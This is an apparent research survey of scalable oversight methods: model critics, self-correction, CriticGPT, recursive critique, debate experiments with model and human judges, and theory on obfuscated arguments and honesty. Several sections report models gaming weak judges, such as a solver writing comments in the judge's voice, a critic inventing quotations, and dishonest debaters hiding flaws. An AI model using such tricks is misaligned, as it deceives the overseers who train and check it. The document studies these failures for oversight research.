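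A labeller who sees eight criticisms might accept some bad ones. To check for this, other labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw that they recorded. Readers who saw criticisms found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted readers. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques to be valid, almost the same as the 73% for unassisted readers. Assisted readers wrote 0.96 valid critiques per summary, up from 0.62 without assistance.

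This is good evidence that the critic directed people to real flaws. But the assisted readers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and people could check one of these summaries unaided in around ten minutes. In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, labellers chose the better of two answers. Critiques written by people improved their choices, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise.

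More capable models wrote better critiques, even though their summaries were harder to fault. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the strongest model's. When labellers did find a flaw, the stronger models were still more likely to have written a helpful critique of their own summary. Human critiques remained clearly better than any model's.

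The larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries. For each summary, the model wrote several critiques, chose the one it scored as most helpful and rewrote the summary to address it. These rewrites were better than both the original summaries and single rewrites made without a critique. Small models gained nothing from either kind of rewriting. However, making eight rewrites without critiques and keeping the one the model scored as least flawed seemed to work at least as well as using critiques, so the stronger argument for critiques is that a person can read them.

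### Generating, detecting and explaining

Saunders and colleagues wanted to compare three abilities of a model on one scale: writing good answers, detecting flawed ones and explaining the flaws. They measured all three by the quality of the answers that result:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the average quality when the model writes N answers and its own flaw detector, the critiqueability task, picks the best one.
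- C is the average quality when the model writes N answers and a critique of each, a person rates how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer with the least severe valid criticism wins.

In their main tests, N was 2. Suppose that 60% of a model's cost estimates are sound, with a quality of 1, and the rest are flawed, with a quality of 0. G is then 0.6. If the model writes two independent estimates, both are sound 36% of the time, both are flawed 16% of the time, and 48% of the time there is one of each. The choice matters only for these mixed pairs. If the method of choosing picks the sound estimate in a share s of them, the average quality is

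0.36 + 0.48s

Suppose the flaw detector picks correctly in 90% of mixed pairs. D is then 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.792. Suppose also that the critic names the real flaw in 60% of flawed estimates, and that the person rejects every false criticism. In the other 40% of mixed pairs, the person has no valid criticism and picks at random, so s is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and C is 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.744.

| Gap | Calculation | Size in the example |
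|---|---|---|
| GD | D − G | 0.792 − 0.600 = 0.192 |
| GC | C − G | 0.744 − 0.600 = 0.144 |
| CD | D − C | 0.792 − 0.744 = 0.048 |

The positive GD gap means the model can recognise some bad estimates that it can't avoid writing. The positive GC gap means people could use its critiques to get better estimates. The positive CD gap means the detector responds to some flaws that the critic fails to convey to a person.

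On hard tasks, developers would have to train a model on human judgments made with the help of critiques. If the critic can't explain what is wrong with a certain kind of answer, people will approve those answers and training will reinforce them. Saunders and colleagues therefore want C to be at least as high as G, and ideally as high as D, so that a person can learn of every flaw the model can detect.

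On summaries, all three gaps were positive. Larger models were better at detecting and explaining flaws, but the CD gap stayed about the same across model sizes. The researchers also tested four tasks for which a program could check every answer and critique. The CD gap was positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle about choosing true or false values to satisfy a list of conditions. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers, for RACE, a test of reading comprehension, and, according to the appendix, for alphabetising.

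### What a gap between D and C could mean

The worrying interpretation is that a model has relevant knowledge that it doesn't put into words. It might consistently mark a certain kind of cost estimate as flawed, yet write in its critique only that a sentence is unclear. A planner who relied on the critiques would then approve estimates that the model had marked as flawed. A separate approach is to read such knowledge from the model's internal states.

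Part of the gap may have more innocent causes. Some judgments are hard to explain. People recognise a cat at once, for example, but struggle to say why it isn't a dog. A detector can also be right without identifying any flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest it might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor.

The critic may also have needed more training. It learned from about half as many examples as the detector, and writing a critique is harder than answering yes or no. C rose when the model chose the best of eight critiques, and rose further when a person saw all eight, but it still seemed to fall short of D. Another problem is that labellers from the same pool provided the detector's training labels and judged the quality of the summaries. If they regularly overlooked some kind of flaw, a detector that had learned to overlook it too would not score any lower.

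The negative gaps probably come from the person or program that checks the critiques inside C. In the RACE task, the model answers two questions with four options each, and a critique names one wrong answer and corrects it. Suppose one set of answers is right and another contains a single mistake. The flawed set has six possible corrections, and the checker accepts only the right one, which a critic that guesses at random will pick one time in six. The final choice is then correct in 1/6 + (5/6 × 1/2), or about 58%, of cases, while a detector that guesses at random would be correct in 50%.

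C therefore includes some of the checker's knowledge, so the measured gap can understate how much a model can detect but not explain. Even a model with a negative gap may detect things it can't explain.

In another test, with no person involved, the largest model had to tell an honest summary from a misleading one, using either its flaw detector or the helpfulness score of its best critique. Writing more critiques improved the critique method, but it never matched the flaw detector. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a simple debate of one answer and one critique, with a model as the judge, would probably train a worse summariser than direct human judgments would. They expected debate to be more useful on tasks where direct judgments are systematically wrong.

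### Critique without human labels of harm

Saunders and colleagues needed thousands of human critiques. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to do without them at Anthropic, using a list of written principles. Their first stage works like this:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
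2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the assistant to criticise its response accordingly. The assistant writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The program asks for a rewritten response without the harmful content. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and revised responses, along with ordinary helpful ones.

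There were about 183,000 harmful prompts, most of them written by a model. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of responses, and another model uses a principle to choose the less harmful response in each pair. These choices replace human labels of harm in reinforcement learning. People still labelled about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness.

The first stage has the same form as one round of amplification and distillation. The assistant uses a principle and some extra model calls to produce a better response, and training produces a model that gives this response directly. People supply the values by writing the principles, but the model determines what each principle means in a particular case.

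Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was not entirely even, because Bai and colleagues now asked workers to prefer a reply that engaged with the request when two were equally harmless. The workers who had trained the older models often rewarded evasive replies. Assistants trained for too long with the new method became harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

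Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary. Small models wrote less harmful revisions after a critique, but critiques made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still better than the original responses. The instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough. They kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent, though that benefit is doubtful if the model would have written the same revision without one.

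### Correcting reasoning without outside help

A model can recognise a harmful reply more easily than a subtle mistake in reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. The models received no outside information about whether they were right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
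|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from the same kind of prompt. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the answer key, which the program had used to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has only five options, and two more attempts picked at random from the untried ones would have raised the score to 87.9%.

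Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. In terms of the three abilities, it was too weak at detecting flaws to identify which answers it should leave alone. The models in Saunders and colleagues' experiment had been trained on human judgments of flaws, and they could keep the original summary when the detector rated it above the rewrite. In that experiment too, small models that had to accept every rewrite did especially badly.

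Adding more critics of the same kind did not help much. When three copies of ChatGPT read each other's solutions and revised their own, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total. A majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent self-correction only made up for a bad prompt. In one task, the model had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. Having the model review its own text had raised the share of concepts it used from 44% to 67%, but the first prompt had not clearly asked for all of them. With a clear prompt, the first attempt used 81.8%, and reviewing lowered this to 75.1%.

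These findings all concern models from 2023 with no special training as critics. Huang and colleagues note that outside feedback does help. For example, a program that runs a model's code can report exactly which test failed.

### A critic for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave the critic much more training. Their CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, reads a programming question and an answer, quotes suspect parts of the code and comments on them.

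Training a code critic with human feedback requires people to judge which of several critiques is best, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors explained each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the contractors agreed less about which critiques were good.

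Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers roughly extrapolated that a model without this training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to find inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did.

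The cost was a large number of invented bugs and trivial complaints, more than people produced. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. A higher λ finds more bugs and invents more. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer problems than it did alone and still covered about as much, so the person remained useful as a filter.

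McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique found a substantial flaw in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second labeller gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the first group contained only answers that the critic had flagged. Because the rating did not change substantially for about three-quarters of the flagged answers, the critic is useful for deciding which answers to check again but can't replace the check. The researchers did not test whether a model trained on the improved labels would write better code.

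### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard for a person to judge, a second critic could examine it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each level of critique is easier than the level below it. In their first experiment, 32 college graduates did all the work. Some answered multiple-choice exam questions. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also read two critiques, and so on.

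On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques and 93.8% one level higher. But each level also builds on more work than the one below it. When Wen and colleagues used majority votes to give the lower levels the same total effort, the figures were 85.9%, 88.3%, 91.2% and 93.8%. This removes much of the original gain, and with 64 questions, the last step is a difference of fewer than two questions.

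The same participants then judged the work of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that outperformed them on these tests. Alone, they scored 43.8% on harder mathematics questions. They scored 68.8% after reading the model's answers, which were 63.3% accurate, and 70.3% after also reading its critiques. With another level of critique, their score fell to 65.6%. On an English test, the corresponding scores with help were 67.2%, 64.1% and 71.9%. The model's work clearly helped people judge, but adding levels did not steadily improve their scores.

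When models did all the work, higher levels rarely improved on the first answers, because the critics mostly followed whatever agreement they were shown. This is clearest where both answers were wrong. In those cases Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, reached the right answer in 13.6% of its critiques, 4.8% of its critiques of critiques and 2.7% at the level above. Qwen2.5-14B did so 1% to 2% of the time at every level, though it kept the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers were right. Following agreement is a serious weakness in a tree built from copies of one model, since a critic that accepts agreement as evidence won't correct a mistake the copies share.

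### Finding and confirming errors in 2026

Newer systems separate two jobs that Saunders and colleagues called critique and helpfulness. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces *OSVerify*, a system for checking solutions to difficult problems. One agent proposes as many possible errors as it can, and another decides whether each one is real and serious. The assumption is that judging one proposed error is easier than judging a whole solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) supports this with an earlier finding that models that fail to locate a mistake can often correct it once shown where it is.

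The second agent has to be very reliable. If the first proposes ten errors in a sound solution and the second wrongly confirms each with a probability of 2%, independently, the system will reject that solution about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the first agent proposes more errors, it will find more real ones but also raise this figure. The same trade-off applied to CriticGPT.

Whether checking is easier than generating depends on the task and the model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work that found no advantage for checking on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and other work in which models were better at generating than at checking. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) compares answering with finding errors in reasoning, using models that reason about sound recordings. The two abilities tend to rise together, but one Qwen model was fairly good at answering and much worse at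 finding errors, while two small Gemma models were competitive critics even though their answers were only moderately good. A model's score on a task is therefore a poor guide to how well it can criticise work on that task.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding test of frontier models' judgment, though it does not compare that judgment with their ability to design experiments. The researchers took experiments from published machine-learning papers and made an altered copy of each with one serious flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. A model had to pick the sounder design, and it got credit only if it chose correctly whichever design came first. Random guessing would score 25%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The researchers removed the pairs that were easy for a group of models. They estimate that 86% of the remaining pairs are valid, so even a perfect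 judge might not score 100%.

They also examined cases where a model chose correctly in only one order, to see whether it had been lucky. Another model compared its explanation with a description of the planted flaw. For the more capable models, the explanation identified the flaw in more than 86% of these cases. So when these models detect a flaw, they can usually say what it is, which is more encouraging than the gap Saunders and colleagues found in 2022. But the test makes explaining easy, because the two designs are side by side and a model only has to look at what differs.

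The explanations for wrong choices are less reassuring. Models praised flawed designs for being specific, openly described or in line with common practice. One model judged a design that left failed cases out of its results. It wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original came first, but that it dealt with the problem "perfectly" when the original came second.

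## Debaters and judges made from pretrained models

Critique becomes debate when whoever wrote an answer can reply to the critic and the side that persuades the judge gets a reward. The debaters proposed in 2018 would have started by producing random letters, but a pretrained model can argue for the metro in clear prose from the first round. It can also make broad claims that an opponent can test, which Kovařík and Carey thought critical to debate's success.

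Earlier training also affects how the model debates. Developers usually tune assistant models to be honest, so a model told to defend a false answer may argue badly, and the true answer may then win even if the debate format doesn't favor it. The same tuning rewards answers that people like, which can train the model to be persuasive. Using a model as the judge, usually a weaker one, makes it practical to run thousands of debates.

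Experiments with pretrained debaters put different amounts of pressure on them to win. Prompting gives a model the rules and a side to defend, and winning has no effect on the model. Best-of-N selection samples N versions of a speech and keeps the most persuasive, but leaves the weights unchanged. Self-play training updates the weights based on the judge's verdicts. Only self-play training matches the 2018 proposal, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters whose training has converged.

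### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. One copy of GPT-4-Turbo defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. For each speech, a model that also had not read the story picked the most persuasive of 16 sampled versions.

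The main baseline was consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer while the judge asks questions. That answer is wrong half of the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half the gap. Earlier short debates between people on the same test had mostly failed to help.

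Khan and colleagues also measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points higher wins 64% of the time. Across 20 debaters, the same model was rated higher when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Selecting for persuasion therefore made judges more accurate in debate, though it made them less accurate in consultancy. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) found a similar effect by instead evolving debate prompts over 15 generations. The prompts that won more often also led to more accurate verdicts.

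This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the setting favours honest debaters. As in the game with images of digits, a debater could show misleading evidence but could not pass off false evidence as real.

### Debates with nothing hidden

A system much more capable than its judge would also reason better, and quotations can't make up for that difference. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In the others, which covered subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

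Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. That is a low bar, because a consultant who is wrong half of the time can leave a judge worse off than no help at all. A harder comparison is with the judge answering alone:

| Judge | Debate when a text is hidden | Debate on text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
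| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Even on the tasks with a hidden text, judges did best when they could read it themselves. Neither adding rounds nor choosing the best of four speeches made a significant difference. Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict tended to hurt or have no effect, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments.

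The results look better for debate when the model picks its own side, as it would in practice. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model picked the correct answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, judges mostly accepted its choice, right or wrong. In debate, they were slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly. This trade is useful for training, because training reinforces the mistakes that the judge accepts.

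*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That fits the last row of the table, where the judge and the debaters were the same model. The weakest judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. In its test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% for the two stronger groups.

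Human judges may gain more from debate than model judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used little-known topics such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides and no hidden text. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The human gain is real, but 57.6% is not far above guessing between two options. Weighted votes by groups of people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

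### Training debaters by self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, returned to QuALITY with hidden stories and trained the debaters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then trained against itself:

1. At each of its turns, the debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side, and the program plays out the debate after each.
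2. A version of GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts, judges the finished debates. Its average confidence in the debater's side is the reward, r, for that speech.
3. Training makes the better speech more likely, by an amount that depends on the difference in reward.

The target probability for preferring speech 0 over speech 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−7(r₀ − r₁)))

If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, training aims for a preference of about 80% for the first. Two rounds of this training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody trained the debaters to improve it. Training a consultant the same way produced no such rise.

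To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines. These are the average accuracies over all stages of training:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, for one side | 68% |
| One consultant for each side, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants together, neither having seen the other's speech | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from the judge hearing both sides. Letting the sides answer each other added only two points, and judges were just as accurate in single-round debates, where neither side could reply. So refutation, central to the 2018 argument, helped little here. Competition seemed to improve what the models learned to write. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while trained consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over almost perfectly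 to a judge they had not trained with, while the consultants' skill carried over much less.

Unlike in the 2018 game, Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so the same weights learned to defend truths and falsehoods.

### Debate training in 2026

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could stop a model from learning to fool its judge. Alice solves a competition-style maths problem and Bob criticises the solution. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge is a weaker model that stays fixed during training, and it votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

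When Alice trained without Bob, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of the solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key.

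The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more, because developers would not know when to stop training on tasks with no answer key. In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode this instruction and accuracy reached a similar peak. This test is mild because a prompt is much easier to override than behavior trained into the weights.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. The prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, which Bob often did early in training, but later Bob rarely conceded and picked at the wording of problems instead. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its chain of thought, Bob invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting Alice reply repaired much of the damage. In early runs with no word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped critiques at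 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which solutions improved while the critic won through spurious complaints.

In a further test, only Bob was trained, using the answer key. Bob became fairly good at classifying solutions as right or wrong, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between detecting a flaw and explaining it, though here part of the cause may be that the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

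It remains unclear how much the critic has to learn. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a cheap stand-in for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. For each question it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. If the judge's scores rank N solutions from worst (1) to best (N), the chance that selecting the best of n random draws picks the solution at rank k is

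(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 10 draws from 50 solutions, the top-ranked solution is selected 18% of the time, and one of the top five is selected 65% of the time. Increasing the number of draws, n, therefore imitates stronger training against the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference, so a prompted critic seemed to be enough.

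Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite: in their preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice helped little or not at all. The two findings are compatible if a fixed critic fails only under stronger optimization pressure. Training can produce tricks that the original model would almost never use, whereas selection can only choose among speeches the model already writes. Arcadia Alignment also tested only a few dozen questions.

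### The biases of model judges

Debate relies on the judge's mistakes being hard to exploit, but model judges make some systematic ones. Khan and colleagues found that their judges favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, so they capped the word count and ran each debate with the answers in both orders. Arnesen and colleagues started with a judge that agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts to try to correct this.

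A judge's regular mistakes are also easy to learn to exploit. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their maths problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at maths did. They suggest a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any question, while a mathematical technique works only on some.

Judges may also favour text like their own, as Goel and colleagues found with free-text answers. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. They suspected a broader form of a bias that Panickssery and colleagues described that year, in which a model prefers its own writing to other models'. This preference should roughly cancel out if both debaters are copies of one model, but it would not if the city asked a model to choose between a proposal from a similar model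 and one from a very different model.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a perfect judge needs an honest debater who can find the flaw in a false argument. In experiments with people, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make the flaw impossible to find (*Debate update*, 2020). They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a tunnel under the river will stay dry. She divides it into 1,000 sections and argues that each one is sound. Bob knows from similar tunnels that this one will leak, but he doesn't know where. If only one section is faulty and he contests one at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the faulty one. Alice may not know where the fault is either. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in any range, so he always knew which half to contest.

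Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has published. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard. But they built arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

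In their recipe, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and argues that the claim supports the answer. If the answer is wrong and the argument rests on 20 such claims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a million, assuming they are independent. The argument therefore almost certainly contains false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones they are.

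The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can need just as many steps. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is probably sound and the other says it probably has a flaw somewhere. The steps the judge checks will all be correct if the argument is honest, and almost all will be correct if it is dishonest.

This matters particularly for pretrained models, which learn much of what they know by generalising from examples. Such a model may be right that the tunnel will leak without any chain of reasoning that a person could follow. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could draw out this kind of knowledge. They concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that the conclusion would be wrong only if there were many flaws. They believed that amplification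 faces the same limit.

### Two theoretical replies

The 2018 theorem allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that limit how much the honest debater needs. One model writes out its reasoning, the other looks for a faulty step, and a person judges only a small part of the record. For any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps, they prove under certain assumptions that the honest side can win with polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, so a person checking a long contract might read only a few sentences.

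The debaters in this theory have to predict what a person would say about each step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that they can do so from what they learned in pretraining and self-play. Only the judge's checks then take up human time. The theory also assumes that the model can write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had long enough, which excludes hunches.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) addresses obfuscation by changing the second debater's role. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true and no longer has to name the faulty one. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that part.

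In the tunnel case, Bob can give each section a 99.9% chance of being sound. If faults are independent, the chance that the whole tunnel stays dry is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When Alice can't tell which section is faulty, she can't find an estimate to exploit, so an obfuscated argument no longer gives her an advantage.

However, an honest Alice may suffer too. If the tunnel is sound, Bob's estimate for each section is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but his estimate for the whole tunnel is 37% instead of 100%. The protocol therefore requires stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts make little difference to the conclusion. A ridership forecast that adds up estimates for 1,000 neighbourhoods would be stable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscation for problems that have sufficiently stable decompositions. A true answer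 is not guaranteed to have a stable argument.

The guarantee also requires Bob to play a best response to Alice, and training has to produce that behaviour. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows in a related model that the choice of training objective can decide whether debate works. If the responding debater minimises its worst-case loss, it has no reason to look for errors, because in the worst case it loses every round whatever it does. In one example, debate makes many mistakes under this objective but few when the debaters minimise regret, which measures how much worse they did than they could have done.

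In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the prover and the estimator on QuALITY, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training led to uninformative play or to exploitation of the estimator's weaknesses. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training finds, and argue that the model's small size was not the only cause. Their experiment can't establish this, because a model this small may be unable to divide a claim about a passage of several thousand words into sensible parts, whatever the incentives.

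## What the designs assumed about the honesty of the model

When researchers prompt debaters instead of training them, the outcome depends partly on how honest the model already was. The same is true of a question tree built from prompts.

### Three properties called honesty

A model's statements may be true, match what the model represents as true, or be made without intent to mislead. These properties often occur together, but a statement can lack any one of them and still have the others.

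| What the model does | Truthful | Honest | Not misleading on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an outdated tunnel cost that it represents as correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a cost it represents as too low, to help the metro's case, but the figure happens to be right | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the correct building cost but leaves out running costs so that the metro looks cheap | Yes | Yes | No |
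| Invents figures for a character in a story, as the user asked | No | No | Yes |

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, recommend truthfulness as the standard for AI systems because an evaluator can test it by comparing a statement with the world, while testing honesty requires finding out what the model believes. They also see a loophole in an honesty standard, since a system rewarded for making a false statement has an incentive to start believing it. They call this "strategic delusion".

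One definition of a lie is a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This does not require an intention to deceive, so a model trained only to increase sales could lie to customers even if nothing inside it resembled a plan to deceive them.

Evans and colleagues list amplification and debate among the ideas that might lead to truthful AI beyond human level. These methods were supposed to produce truthfulness, but when developers build them by prompting a language model, the model must already be largely truthful.

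### Where each design needs honesty

In the 2018 version of amplification, X started from random weights and learned only from H's answers, so at first it had no knowledge to withhold and no opinions from other sources. Christiano and colleagues also expected its bad answers to be incoherent or useless, which would make them easy to notice.

A pretrained model has already learned from text written for other purposes, and its false answers can be as fluent as its true ones. Askell and colleagues worried that prompting such a model would produce an "honest-seeming facade". For example, the model might imply that it can book a flight because the helpful assistants in its training data can. The researchers wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, which it can't learn just by imitating a humble expert.

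H can still catch a false subanswer by asking further questions. Irving and colleagues say that amplification assumes lying is harder than questioning a lie when people ask the questions and judge the answers. In a tree built from prompts, the model often does both, as well as answering the questions.

Debate requires less of its players, which only have to play to win and be about equally strong. The game is meant to make honesty the best strategy. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour but rejected the idea because nobody could define honesty in advance, so the two might agree on lies that sounded consistent.

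The game also has to reward debaters for honestly admitting ignorance. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to favour a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If Alice says nobody can predict ridership in 2060, Bob can win by producing a forecast that stands up to her objections. Developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a case where Alice should have admitted ignorance and Bob failed to point this out.

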